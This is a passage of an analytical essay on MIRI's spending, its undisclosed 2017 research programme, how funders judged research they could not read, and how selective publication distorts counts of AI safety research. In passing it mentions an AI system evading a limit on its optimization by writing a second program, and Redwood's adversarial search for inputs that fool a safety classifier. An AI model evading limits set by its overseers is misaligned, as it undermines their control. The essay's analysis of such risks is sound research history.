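After 2017, most of MIRI's money was probably paying for work it did not intend to publish, so the figures cannot show that it became more than a hundred times less efficient in six years. MIRI also did not pay for everything on the list. The 2018 figure of $1.8 million per paper includes two papers whose first authors were not on its staff.

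The items also differ too much to average. The 2014 figure is low partly because brief notes count as much as full papers. For 2016, "Logical Induction" and its abridged version count as two articles. According to the charity reviewer, three of the six MIRI papers from 2017 mostly explained older ideas more clearly. For 2020, counting the 17 pieces of public work instead of the single article reduces the cost per item from $7.7 million to about $450,000.

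Publication also lags research. Matching each year's articles with the previous year's expenses lowers the 2018 figure to $1.1 million and the 2019 figure to $1.2 million. A one-year lag therefore explains some of the increase, but both figures are still several times higher than the 2017 figure.

Comparisons with other groups have the same problem. For 2019, the charity reviewer discussed six works from CHAI, which spent $2.0 million, and two from MIRI. That is about $330,000 per work for CHAI and $3.0 million per work for MIRI. CHAI's figure would be even lower if the reviewer had covered all its papers. But by then MIRI, unlike CHAI, did not aim to publish most of its work.

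MIRI's share of the field's papers is an equally misleading measure of its size. Its three listed articles for 2019 equal about 4% of the 73 technical papers that Riedel and Deibel found for that year, although MIRI was one of the early field's largest employers and probably accounted for 30% to 45% of technical spending.

Cost per article is more useful as a rough guide to how much of MIRI's spending led to papers that outsiders could read. If each of the six articles from 2018 to 2020 had cost as much as the average article in 2017, together they would have cost $1.8 million, about a tenth of the $17.4 million MIRI spent in those years. The rest paid for blog posts, workshops, administration and private research, in proportions that can't be determined from the publication list.

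## What is known about the undisclosed research

MIRI does not appear to have released the code or the main results of its 2017 research programme. But it described the programme's aims, recruited openly for it and later announced that it had gone badly, and several people who worked at MIRI have mentioned it since. These statements make it fairly clear what MIRI was attempting and how the attempt ended, but they say almost nothing about what the researchers built.

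### A replacement for gradient descent

The programme grew out of separate ideas from Soares, Yudkowsky and Benya Fallenstein, who had written the 2014 agenda with Soares. Fallenstein began the programme's predecessor around 2015, when nobody at MIRI knew whether her intuitions would work out. In its 2018 announcement, MIRI described the work under three broad themes.

The most ambitious line of research was a search for new foundations for optimization that did not rely on gradient descent, the method developers use to train nearly all modern neural networks. Gradient descent calculates how a network's error would change if each of its adjustable numbers changed slightly, then moves every number a little in the direction that reduces the error.

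Suppose there is only one number, w, and the error is (w − 3)². At w = 0 the slope of the error is −6, so a step size of 0.1 moves w to 0.6. The slope there is −4.8, so the next step moves w to 1.08. Further steps bring w closer to 3. The procedure needs only the slope, so it works even if nobody understands why 3 is the right answer. With billions of numbers, developers can end up with a system that performs well for reasons they can't explain.

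MIRI feared that such a system might pursue a goal other than the one its developers trained it on. It wanted an optimizer as widely applicable as gradient descent that people could understand and direct from the start, and it cared much less about speed and convenience. Soares wrote that the new optimizers would not recognize cat pictures anytime soon.

MIRI also hoped to make parts of cognition transparent, so that a person could look at the system and recognise the thinking in it. Programs built from hand-written rules and symbols, often called "good old-fashioned AI", already have some of this transparency, but MIRI ruled out simply going back to them. It gave no example of a part of cognition it had in mind.

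The third theme sounds most like ordinary experimental work. MIRI planned to experiment with alignment problems deeper than any researchers had previously put into a computer environment. Soares did not name the problems, but he gave recruits one example of a question the work might help with: how to limit the amount of optimization inside an optimizer without leaving loopholes. A system might evade a crude limit by writing a second program to do the extra searching.

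These descriptions would fit many very different projects. Soares wrote that there were many "shallow, foolish, or otherwise doomed" ways to look for new foundations, but that he thought MIRI's way had a chance. Outsiders could not tell whether he was right about MIRI's.

### Haskell and type theory

MIRI wrote much of its code in Haskell, a programming language popular with mathematically minded programmers. A Haskell program consists mostly of functions in the mathematical sense, which always return the same output for the same input. Every value has a type, such as "whole number" or "list of names". Before the program can run, software called a compiler checks that the types fit together and rejects the program if they don't.

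Type theory is the mathematics behind such checks. In its richer forms, a type can express a mathematical statement, and a program of that type is a proof of the statement. In its December 2019 fundraising appeal, MIRI (2019) wrote that a significant part of its work was in Haskell and benefited from experience with dependent types, which can refer to particular values.

An ordinary type for a function that joins two lists records only that it turns two lists into one. A dependent type can also require that lists of lengths m and n produce a list of length m + n, so code that mistakenly drops an item fails the check. The check covers every possible pair of lists, not just the pairs somebody tested.

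Soares advertised the new work as "empirically grounded computer science" with clear feedback, such as "did my code type-check?" and "do we have a proof?" Both questions are about whether reasoning is valid, and a researcher can answer them without observing how any trained system behaves. Experiments might reveal errors that these checks miss. For example, someone who misunderstood what makes an optimizer safe could write the mistaken condition into a type, and the compiler would accept code that met it.

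### The engineers

Before 2017, the only way MIRI knew to speed up its research was to hire a rather unusual kind of mathematician. It then came to believe that strong engineers from many backgrounds could contribute. Candidates had to be as capable as a very good programmer at Google, but they did not need a doctorate, research experience or a background in machine learning. People had to live in Berkeley to work on the projects MIRI found most exciting.

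The recruits MIRI announced in 2019 included Jeremy Schlatter, a software engineer who had worked at Google and on OpenAI's bot for the video game Dota 2, and Rafe Kennedy, an independent researcher on existential risk who had worked at a data science startup. MIRI did not say which of its new staff worked on the undisclosed programme. At least one, Evan Hubinger, had a public research agenda, so the programme grew by fewer people than MIRI hired.

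The fullest description of daily work comes from *I’m Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, in which Shlegeris, a MIRI researcher, answered questions from the public in November 2019. He wrote that his technical work was mostly on undisclosed research and involved thinking about various kinds of mathematics and "implementing things related to the math". This took up only about half his time, and he spent the rest on recruitment and outreach, including most of the technical interviews for MIRI's engineering jobs. Because even a researcher on the undisclosed work did not do research full-time, headcounts would exaggerate how much research MIRI was getting done.

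Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell programmer, was MIRI's best-paid employee. According to ProPublica, he received $221,795 in 2018, $428,513 in 2019, $399,839 in 2020 and $599,902 in 2021. In 2019 he received about 13% of all wages at MIRI, and that pay could easily be seen as the most visible cost of the secret programme.

Kmett's salary was probably not mainly a cost of the 2017 programme. His goal was to improve programming languages that are both efficient and highly reliable, and MIRI had hired him so that he could pursue it. After about 16 months of working with MIRI, he described himself as working "around the edges", removing obstacles in nearby areas of research. Some of his projects needed too much outside feedback to be done in private. He did sometimes help with the closed projects, by suggesting another way to frame a problem or offering software libraries and contacts. MIRI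 also valued him for recruiting, and he had attended perhaps eight to ten of its workshops. Further evidence is that his pay rose by half in 2021, after MIRI's leaders had stopped concentrating on the 2017 programme.

Kmett still worked for MIRI when he wrote this, and he praised the arrangement warmly. But he had little reason to play down his part in the research MIRI's leaders cared about most, so his description of his role is believable.

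### From "steady progress" to "largely failed"

In a 2018 post meant partly to recruit staff, Soares wrote that nobody involved expected the research to end soon. He added that some at MIRI hoped it might eventually lead to a way to tackle every basic problem in alignment.

A year later Soares was less confident. He told donors in December 2019 that he sensed "steady progress", because he felt a little less confused each week. As an example, he said researchers might notice that three seemingly unrelated problems all called for order theory, the mathematics of ranking and comparing things. Often some pairs cannot be ranked. The sets {1} and {1, 2} can be ordered because one contains the other, but {1} and {2} cannot. Soares meant this only as an example of the sort of thing that happened, so order theory may not have been important to the programme.

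Soares also admitted that he was disappointed, because he had expected exciting results sooner and had instead spent much of his time clearing up his own confusions. He predicted that results he found more exciting would come before too long. MIRI was trying to raise $1 million at the time, which gave him a reason to sound hopeful, so his admission is more credible than his optimism.

In December 2020, Soares said MIRI's undisclosed research had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. According to MIRI, this was partly because the work was moving too slowly. Its leaders thought general AI might arrive before the research could influence how companies built it. There is little reason to doubt Soares's statement, since it went against MIRI's interests and he was the person best placed to know. MIRI held no formal fundraiser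 that winter.

Soares's statement was about his and Yudkowsky's hopes, and he did not report that a particular optimizer had failed a particular test. A programme would count as a failure by his standard whether it produced useful ideas too slowly or produced nothing. Soares and others still had some hope for the underlying theory, and some of the staff set out to rescue the work.

Soares could not tell whether the research had not succeeded because of poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flawed theory. The cause affects whether MIRI should now publish. Publishing a flawed theory would save other people from repeating the mistake and would be unlikely to speed up AI. But if the theory was sound and MIRI executed it badly, a larger company might succeed with it, and the original worry about disclosure would still apply.

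The claim that engineers would speed things up also looks doubtful in hindsight. MIRI's research team grew by eight in the two years to December 2019, yet progress in 2019 was slower than Soares had expected. The extra engineers may still have helped, since new staff take time to become useful and some worked on other things. But the programme ended before outsiders could see any benefit from them.

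### Departures

MIRI announced in December 2020 that some of the programme's staff were leaving because it was moving away from the work they were best suited to. Others were trying different experiments. MIRI did not publish names or numbers.

The tax filings offer a rough check on how many people left. Two of MIRI's five best-paid non-officer employees in 2020 were not among the top five in 2021, and Kmett had also dropped off the list by 2022. Total wages fell by 3% in 2021, or by 9% excluding Kmett's. These figures fit a moderate number of departures rather than a mass exit, although new hires may have replaced some of those who left.

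Shlegeris is one of the few whose later career is clear. According to Redwood Research, he has worked on experimental alignment research there since mid-2021 and now runs the nonprofit. Kmett became head of software at Groq, which makes AI hardware.

Hubinger left MIRI for Anthropic after three years as a research fellow. In *Why I’m joining Anthropic*, he wrote that he had nothing in particular against MIRI and would continue to do theoretical research. His departure is poor evidence about the 2017 programme because his work had always been public.

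### Later accounts

Former staff have written little about the programme itself. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* (2026), a long discussion of Redwood's history with Greenblatt, Shlegeris mentioned in passing that by 2021 MIRI had "kind of given up on" the big thing he had been working on there. This agrees with what MIRI had already announced. He did not criticise the work, although his later career in a different kind of research might incline him to judge it harshly.

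In a comment on a fundraising post by MIRI (2025), MIRI employee Duncan Sabien described an ambitious research push involving many people that was "absolutely the right bet" but had produced essentially nothing. Sabien also called the agent foundations work a clear success. This was a personal opinion, given while MIRI was asking for donations. An employee would then have an obvious motive to defend the bet, but much less reason to volunteer how little it had produced.

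Sabien's dates for the push, 2020 and 2021, do not quite match those of the programme, which began in 2017 and which MIRI's leaders had turned away from by the end of 2020. Sabien may have meant its final phase, the attempt to rescue it, or another project. Another participant in the discussion had asked what kind of projects the hidden ones were and how many hours went into them, but Sabien's reply gave no figures for this one.

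Former staff may have published few accounts for reasons other than contentment. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, wrote in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* that fear was a large part of the reason for not posting more about that time. Others may have said nothing because they had agreed to keep the work confidential or thought a failed project was not worth describing. Taylor left in the year the programme began, and so could not have seen most of it.

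These accounts agree that the programme failed, but they all come from people who worked at MIRI, and several may only repeat the leaders' verdict. Their agreement is therefore closer to a single opinion than to several independent findings. No outside researcher seems to have examined the work and reported on its quality.

A later project hints at what Soares still found promising. Thomas Kwa, the junior researcher whose team worked with Soares in 2022 and 2023, asked him what research he would approve of outside the team's main direction. According to Bird Concept and colleagues, they came up with two ideas. One was to get a "white-box" system, whose workings people can inspect, to solve Winograd schemas. These are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", a reader must know something about trophies and suitcases to see that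 "it" is the trophy. The other idea was to understand how neural networks transfer the style of one work to another. Kwa worked on these on and off for a few months without much progress.

The Winograd idea resembles the 2018 aim of making parts of cognition transparent, but the team started nearly two years after MIRI stopped treating the programme as its main effort. The resemblance shows that Soares's interests were fairly stable, not that anyone had tried the same thing before 2020.

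### MIRI's turn to policy and communications

After December 2020, MIRI's leaders considered replacing the programme by hosting several different approaches, committing to an entirely new one, or carrying some of the old ideas forward in another form. Agent foundations research continued, but Soares and Yudkowsky did not find a new direction that either wanted to make MIRI's main focus. MIRI had enough money to pursue one, since large donations in 2021 left it with $29.6 million in net assets at the end of that year, more than three times as much as a year earlier.

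MIRI's leaders were also pessimistic about the alignment methods other groups were pursuing. One commenter argued that if no technical approach is likely to be ready in time, slowing down AI is the obvious alternative. The commenter therefore supported the strategy that MIRI (2024) announced that January, which prioritized policy and public communication, but wondered whether people hired for their technical ability could adapt to such different work.

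To some extent, MIRI hired new people instead. By the end of 2024, it had started several new teams and had just over two years of reserves (MIRI, 2024). One of the teams, the Technical Governance Team, studies questions such as how governments could verify limits on AI development. MIRI also did some work in Washington, within the limits US law places on charities.

The best-known product of the new strategy is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. It argues that building AI far more capable than people would very probably kill everyone. Sabien listed the book and the governance team's papers as work that donations had recently funded.

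Three of the earlier researchers, Garrabrant, Demski and Fallenstein, stayed through the change and were still on the payroll in 2024. Fallenstein earned $239,947 that year as a research fellow. MIRI's tax filings do not record what each of them worked on, so outsiders cannot tell whether Fallenstein had continued with any of the ideas behind the programme.

### Was the hidden research empirical?

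The programme is hard to classify because its methods and its goals point in different directions. Its staff built and ran software, but they did so in order to understand concepts better. The answer changes with the definition:

| What makes research "empirical" | Does the 2017 programme qualify? |
|---|---|
| Researchers learn by building and running programs | Yes |
| Engineers do much of the work | Probably |
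| The results come from experiments on machine learning systems | Mostly not, judging by MIRI's descriptions |
| The subject is neural networks trained by gradient descent | No |

The loosest definition is too broad. A mathematician who writes a program to search for counterexamples learns something by running it, but few people would call the resulting theorem empirical. Job titles are also a poor guide, because an engineer can spend all day turning definitions into code.

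In Redwood's first project, by contrast, Shlegeris and his colleagues trained a classifier to stop a language model from continuing a story in a way that injured someone, then looked for inputs that would get past it. Shlegeris and Greenblatt recounted that these techniques made the classifier only somewhat harder to fool than standard methods did. Nobody could have obtained that result by proof, because it depended on measuring how a trained system behaved.

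MIRI judged its own work by how much confusion it removed. Soares and his colleagues acknowledged that for the time being they had to show this mostly through abstract arguments, with only weak support from working demonstrations. Soares advised people who found logical induction dull not to expect more from the new research. The programme was therefore mainly theoretical by the definition used in the earlier sections, which depends on the kind of result.

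There are two reasons to keep the word "mainly". A new optimizer that learned from data would be a machine learning system even without neural networks, so if MIRI built one and measured how it behaved, that was empirical machine learning research, even if the method did not use gradient descent. The planned experiments on alignment problems could also have been empirical machine learning research, depending on whether the programs in them learned anything.

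The mix of research may also have changed over time. In 2017 MIRI was looking for engineers to build and test safety ideas "related to machine learning". By late 2018 it was emphasising Haskell and type theory, and Soares wrote that MIRI was not particularly focused on deep neural networks. Some early work may have been closer to ordinary machine learning than the later descriptions suggest. The research failed and produced few results that the researchers valued, which makes it harder to classify the work by its results.

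One criticism of the early field is that it neglected the systems companies were actually building. Whether this applies to MIRI's 2017 programme depends less on how much code its engineers wrote than on what they studied. MIRI deliberately avoided gradient descent because it thought any general AI built on principles like those of existing systems would be too opaque to align. People who share that view can see the programme as a reasonable attempt to find an alternative, but those who wanted MIRI to study neural networks would have the same complaint about it as about agent foundations.

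## How donors and reviewers judged work they could not read

Open Philanthropy commissioned a detailed outside assessment of MIRI's research in 2016, when MIRI still published most of its results. After 2018, Open Philanthropy continued to rely on its earlier reasoning, although most of MIRI's new research was different in kind and not public.

### The 2016 review

Before making its first grant, Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five noteworthy results from the previous 18 months. It preferred work by newer staff because it wanted to know what an additional hire would contribute. The review involved four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei) and eight outside reviewers, seven of them computer science professors. Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI grantmaking, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda.

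The fifth result was logical induction. MIRI had not written it up, and it asked Open Philanthropy to keep the result confidential, so only Dewey and Christiano heard it presented. Even in MIRI's open period, the outside reviewers did not see the result that MIRI considered more impressive than its older work.

The reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisers also doubted that solving MIRI's research problems was crucial to safety. They agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy called its judgment of the agenda's relevance particularly tentative.

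The main exception was a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar about software that replaces itself. Suppose a program installs a new version only after checking a proof that the new version is safe, and the new version must do the same for its own successor. Because of Gödel's theorems, the program can't simply certify reasoning identical to its own. Fallenstein and Kumar used a series of levels, each making a slightly stronger mathematical assumption than the one it checks. A program with n levels can approve a successor with n − 1, which can approve one with n − 2, and so on.

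Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) quotes an outside expert who estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project, and who noted that nobody had yet tried the method on an actual self-updating program. The two advisers who reviewed the paper were less interested. One thought it about as promising as other safety research. The other thought it less promising, because real AI systems would probably rely on rules of thumb instead of proving theorems. The reviewers could agree that a paper was technically strong and still doubt its value for safety.

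MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made substantial progress, reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much more discussion than they had time for. If that was right, the poor reviews were weak evidence of poor research. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, Soares (2016) conceded that two of the papers were not particularly compelling on their own, but he thought their value lay in the relationship between them, which had led to logical induction. He traced most of the remaining disagreement to two beliefs, neither of which could have been settled by reviewing individual papers: that aligning very capable AI would be very hard without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and that basic research could influence which kind of AI came first.

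The charity reviewer also objected to the review's focus on newer staff, since an organisation can hire productive people while its older staff do less. The reviewer was uncomfortable with the personal ties that Open Philanthropy disclosed between its staff and MIRI's, and noted that the review had not compared MIRI with other groups a donor might support.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 after deciding against a grant of $1.5 million a year, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It made the grant to recognise MIRI's early work on the alignment problem and because it thought its own assessment might be wrong. It was unlikely to keep renewing its support after two or three years without a stronger case that the research was valuable.

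### Dewey's 10%

By July 2017 Dewey had published his own view in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*. Highly reliable agent design was MIRI's name for the core of agent foundations, including logical uncertainty, decision theory and Vingean reflection.

Dewey and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write a detailed case for this research, but found none that both captured MIRI's views and persuaded them. He used a simpler argument instead: people may be unable to intervene once an AI system is capable enough, and developers who lack a satisfying account of how it should reason will make many mistakes, even minor ones of which could be catastrophic. Dewey accepted much of this argument but doubted that MIRI's research would provide that account.

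Dewey's first doubt was whether the theory would apply to real systems. He put the chance at about 25%. MIRI wanted a complete set of axioms for good reasoning, but he knew of no case where such a description had helped anyone explain or fix a problem in an actual AI system. The closest precedent was AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal learning agent. Two accomplished machine learning researchers told him AIXI had inspired them, but he considered that a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI hoped for.

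He also saw few strong advocates for the research among AI researchers, including those who took the risks seriously. Given these doubts, he thought there was about a 20% chance that the research, if it matured and little other alignment research took place, would significantly help people build aligned AI.

Dewey then considered one alternative, training a system to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. He thought this more promising and a better fit with existing machine learning. If it worked, agent foundations would add little, so he lowered his credence to about 10%.

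The lack of advocates was the reason most open to challenge. Dewey thought MIRI's decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy, yet few professional philosophers had taken it up, which he blamed on social barriers and poor communication. He did not think the same problems explained the lack of advocates for the rest of the research, because the reviewers had generally described the papers accurately and AI researchers had shown interest in other topics that MIRI proposed. The distinction is reasonable, but it relies heavily on the judgment of Open Philanthropy's own advisers, which was probably his most important evidence on this point.

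Soares replied in the comments that he was worried about design choices that look minor at first. His example was how the programming language C marks the end of a piece of text, a choice made in the early 1970s that still causes security holes. Another commenter, who could judge only from published writing, suspected that Christiano's alternative looked better mainly because fewer people had criticised it. Christiano answered that his proposals were concrete enough to criticise, since he was already writing code for them.

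Dewey thought a 10% chance was enough to support some of this research, because few others would fund or pursue it. He thought MIRI was about the right size to find out whether the theory was more useful than it looked, and he was ambivalent about funding its growth. MIRI grew over the next two years, but mostly to do other work, so Dewey's estimate doesn't cover the larger organisation or the 2017 research programme.

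### One favourable review

That October, Open Philanthropy sharply increased its support. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) attributes the increase mainly to one very positive review of logical induction. The anonymous reviewer was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in machine learning. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone comparable who was as enthusiastic about MIRI's technical research.

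On balance, the advisers' opinions still left Open Philanthropy sceptical, but it now had better grounds for thinking that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. It wrote that it would not generally give any laboratory so much based on one review, and that it was also relying on MIRI's history, values and unusual perspective. Because it had made other AI grants by then, it worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement. It aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget.

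MIRI's largest institutional funder had changed its judgment because of one reader, who needed a finished result to review. A year later, MIRI began keeping such results private by default.

### The donor's dilemma

The charity reviewer, who had long been impressed by MIRI's research, found the nondisclosure policy "very awkward to deal with". A group that publishes nothing may have discovered something dangerous, but it may also have produced nothing worth publishing, enjoy having exciting secrets, or be hiding misconduct. Donors who give on trust reward all of these equally. But if donors refuse to fund secret work, researchers with dangerous ideas have a financial reason to reveal them.

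In 2019 the reviewer added that MIRI's researchers seemed intelligent, which suggested that they at least believed in their work. But talented people have spent years on pointless projects in isolation. Secrecy also had a drawback if the research was good, because a field that hides its best work looks unproductive to potential recruits.

The reviewer considered three ways out:

- **Exceptional integrity.** Donors could trust people whose moral code they understood and who followed it impeccably. The reviewer did not think this described MIRI, or most other organisations.
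- **Inside access.** Large donors could read the secret research and vouch for it to small donors, or MIRI could live on the large donors' money alone. If MIRI was doing this, the reviewer had not heard about it.
- **Whistleblowers.** Employees might expose wrongdoing while keeping dangerous ideas to themselves.

Inside access is the most practical of these, and the confidential presentation of logical induction in 2016 came close to it. But an insider also has to be able to judge the work. Twelve people took part in the 2016 review, yet Open Philanthropy remained unsure of its conclusions. Small donors would still have to trust the insider. A commenter on MIRI's 2025 fundraiser thought secrecy might be reasonable when asking large private donors for money but was a poor way to raise substantial sums from the public.

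Whistleblowers could help with misconduct, but they are little protection against honest failure, because someone who sincerely believes in an unproductive project has nothing to report.

In 2019 the charity reviewer concluded that it was not possible to donate to MIRI "in good faith" given its lack of disclosure. MIRI admitted that year that its progress had been slower than expected, but this did not change the reviewer's conclusion. The reviewer gave little weight to such reports, good or bad, because they were thought to reflect mostly how optimistic or sales-minded an organisation is.

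### Did openness ever provide a check?

One reader of the 2019 review did not share the worry about abuse. This reader argued that hardly anyone had checked MIRI's research when it was open, since most academics and companies had no interest in it. A few people, such as Christiano, did engage with it, but mostly said they did not see why the approach would work. In the reader's view, they were unlikely to prove that it would fail, so ending their access removed little criticism.

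Another commenter cited Open Philanthropy's reviews as a counterexample, and the first reader agreed. Those reviews had produced a harsh verdict and, after logical induction, a more favourable one. Outside checking was rare, but it affected millions of dollars when it happened. The reader still thought MIRI could mostly work in private, but wanted it to write up a few clear results over the following years, such as the one on tiling agents.

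The same reader would have been far more worried if MIRI had also stopped reporting on its own progress, because outsiders might then have spent five years planning around a programme that MIRI privately considered doomed. MIRI did keep reporting, and a year later it announced that the programme had largely failed. This supports the reader's trust in MIRI's honesty, but it also shows how much outsiders depended on that honesty, because there was no other public sign of the failure.

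A researcher whose work MIRI funded argued instead that donors could fairly judge an organisation only by what it published, but did not have to reject it because it also had secrets. The researcher compared hidden work to overheads, since a charity with high overheads can still be a good choice if it achieves enough with the rest of its money.

This rule avoids both sides of the dilemma. Donors don't have to trust claims they can't check, and researchers gain nothing by revealing a dangerous idea unless it would count as good public work. But hidden research counts for nothing under it, and most of MIRI's research effort after 2018 was hidden. MIRI's public work would have had to justify nearly the whole budget, so a donor could reasonably apply the rule and decline to give.

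### Secrecy and auditing

Jessica Taylor, the former MIRI researcher, made a more general criticism in 2019. She described an AI organisation that expected general AI within 20 years and kept many of its reasons secret because it thought revealing them would help people build it sooner. She did not name the organisation, but one commenter guessed that it was MIRI. Taylor argued that such secrecy conveniently protects a claim from outside audit, and that the claim also helps the people who make it because urgency attracts money.

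The charity reviewer agreed that secrecy makes it easy to hide mediocre work, but thought Taylor was too quick to talk of a scam. A conscientious group with dangerous information would also keep it secret, which would make its case look weaker to the public than it was.

Both points can be true. If good and bad groups are equally likely to adopt secrecy, a donor cannot infer from a group's secrecy which kind it is. Taylor's argument is strongest as a warning about the group's other claims, because outsiders cannot correct its mistakes.

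### What funders wrote after the policy

In February 2019, Open Philanthropy made its first grant to MIRI after the announcement. It wrote in a short explanation that it saw the basic pros and cons much as it had in its past write-ups. It did not mention the nondisclosure policy or say that anyone had seen undisclosed research.

A committee set the size of the grant. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes how staff and trusted outside advisers read the organisations' submissions, discussed them, and each proposed a way to divide a fixed budget. Open Philanthropy then averaged the proposals. If four members propose $1 million for a group and a fifth proposes $6 million, the group receives $2 million, an amount none of them proposed. The size of a grant is therefore weak evidence of what any one member thought of the research.

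Open Philanthropy said that it gave these organisations less oversight and vetting than it would ideally like, and it believed that individual donors sometimes overestimated how deeply it had investigated the organisations. MIRI (2019) quoted the description of the committee's method when it announced the grant.

In 2020 Open Philanthropy awarded a larger grant with almost the same explanation, again without mentioning hidden research. Together with money still due from 2019, the grant came to roughly 60% of the budgets that MIRI (2020) predicted for 2020 and 2021. Open Philanthropy's intended share of the budget had risen from about half, while outsiders could inspect less of the research.

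The Long-Term Future Fund, whose managers distribute other people's donations, gave more detailed reasons for two smaller grants. In its *April 2019* report (2019), a manager took logical induction as some evidence that MIRI's methods could make progress. The manager also trusted MIRI's core staff because they had worked on alignment when it brought neither money nor status, and expected their decisions to be right often, even when they looked strange. The manager also cited the competence of the staff, including Edward Kmett, and support from trusted funders, including Open Philanthropy. The grant was small because MIRI already had enough money.

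A year later another manager, Helen Toner, wrote in the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2020* report that MIRI was hard to evaluate partly because much of its research was not public. She relied on the team's track record, the quality of some recent hires, and signs that established outside reviewers thought highly of its work. Her main example was a decision theory paper that *The Journal of Philosophy* had accepted, evidently "Cheating Death in Damascus", which predates the policy.

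In the same round a third manager, Matt Wage, recommended money for Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit, partly because it published so much, a reason that could not apply to MIRI. He expected the quality of Rethink Priorities' research to be fairly clear, which would help others learn sooner whether to stop funding it.

In these explanations, the funders did not mention access to hidden work, and the reasons they gave did not require it. A funder could still have had access without disclosing it, especially as Soares had wanted the option of sharing results with selected groups.

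### How much a grant reveals

A funder's decision is useful evidence about hidden research if the funder would have decided differently had the research been bad. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 10% chance that a secret project is very valuable, and a funder who has read the work would support it 90% of the time if it is and 30% of the time if it isn't. Learning of the grant should then raise the donor's estimate to 25%, because 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.27) = 0.25. A funder who hasn't read the work and relies on the staff's reputation might support it 90% of the time if it is very valuable and 80% of the time if it isn't. In that case, the grant should raise the donor's estimate to only about 11%.

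These probabilities are invented, but the second case is closer to what the funders described. MIRI's history, the integrity of its staff and the quality of logical induction would have been the same whether the 2017 programme was succeeding or failing. The grants were also for general support, so a funder could back MIRI for its public theory or its workshops while doubting the rest. Open Philanthropy made its 2020 grant about eight months before MIRI reported the programme's failure, and anyone who took the grant as a sign that the hidden work was going well would have been wrong.

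Agreement among several funders is weaker evidence than it seems. The Long-Term Future Fund counted Open Philanthropy's support in MIRI's favour, while Open Philanthropy was warning that donors overestimated its investigations. A donor who treated the two grants as separate endorsements would have counted part of Open Philanthropy's judgment twice.

Funders' wider beliefs about AI mattered too. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* includes one person's recollection of a conversation in which Open Philanthropy staff said that MIRI's chances of funding would be influenced by Open Philanthropy's views on when general AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. This account fits the 2016 review, in which the advisers' doubts depended partly on how soon they thought deep learning might produce transformative AI. A funding decision made on those grounds would reflect the funder's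 forecast more than the quality of MIRI's unpublished results.

Refusals to support MIRI are no more informative about the quality of its research. The charity reviewer stopped recommending a personal donation because the research was hidden, a reason that would have applied even if the research had been excellent.

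## Measuring theoretical and empirical research when part of it is hidden

Funders' decisions reveal little about what kind of research MIRI kept private. Any estimate of how the early field divided its effort between theory and experiment therefore has to allow for this gap in the record. The gap distorts publication counts much more than it distorts calculations based on spending.

### What the policy does to a count of papers

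Suppose MIRI publishes ten theoretical papers a year and the rest of the field publishes ten empirical ones, so half of the published papers are theoretical. If MIRI then releases only two of its ten, the theoretical share falls to two out of twelve, or 17%. The field would seem to have turned towards experiments, although nobody has changed what they work on.

MIRI's listed articles for 2019 made up about 4% of the field's technical papers, but its share of technical spending was probably seven to eleven times as large. A chart of papers by type would therefore give MIRI's research almost no weight.

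If MIRI releases a fifth of its papers, multiplying the public ones by five gives the right totals only if the unreleased papers have the same mix of theoretical and empirical work. They do in the example above, where the eight unreleased papers are also theoretical. But suppose MIRI produces six theoretical results and four empirical ones, and releases two of the theoretical ones. Multiplying by five then gives ten theoretical results and no empirical ones, and no one could detect the error from the public record.

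### Missing not at random

Statisticians classify gaps in data by their cause. If a flood destroys a random tenth of the forms in a survey, the data are "missing completely at random", and the surviving forms still represent everybody. If young people return fewer forms, but those who reply are typical of young people, statisticians can correct for this by giving their forms more weight. This case is confusingly called "missing at random".

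Data are "missing not at random" when the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself, even among people who are otherwise alike. In the usual example, the highest earners refuse to say what they earn, and no weighting of the other answers will recover the missing figures.

MIRI's unpublished results belong in this last category. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) made a safety benefit the usual reason to release a result, so outsiders' access to a result depended on its content. The main write-ups that MIRI listed for 2019 fit this pattern. They were the paper on learned optimization, an essay on why the field should develop methods that work without models of humans, a decision theory paper first presented in 2017, and a guide for people starting research groups. All four are useful to readers outside MIRI, and two are more advice to the field than new technical results.

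Weighting the public work by author or programme would not account for the main results of the 2017 research programme, which were never published. At most, it could adjust for differences in how much researchers published. Evan Hubinger's research was public by default, for example, so one could count it at face value and give more weight to the work of colleagues who published less.

All six articles on MIRI's list for 2018 to 2020 are theoretical, but whether this is evidence that MIRI did mostly theory depends on how it chose what to release. If it released results at random, the list is strong evidence, because the chance that all six would be theoretical if half of MIRI's results were empirical is (1/2)⁶, or about 1.6%. If MIRI never released empirical results, all six would be theoretical whatever the true mix was, so the list is no evidence about the mix.

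MIRI worried about theoretical insights as well as practical work, so its hidden results could be mostly theoretical, as its descriptions of the 2017 programme suggest. Its published work could therefore underrepresent either theoretical or empirical research.

Selective publication also affects MIRI's reputation. *2018 AI safety literature review and charity* (2018) describes MIRI as focusing on mathematics that academics are unlikely to produce. This is a fair description of the work outsiders could read, but by then MIRI had been running a programme built around software for more than a year.

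### Bounds on spending

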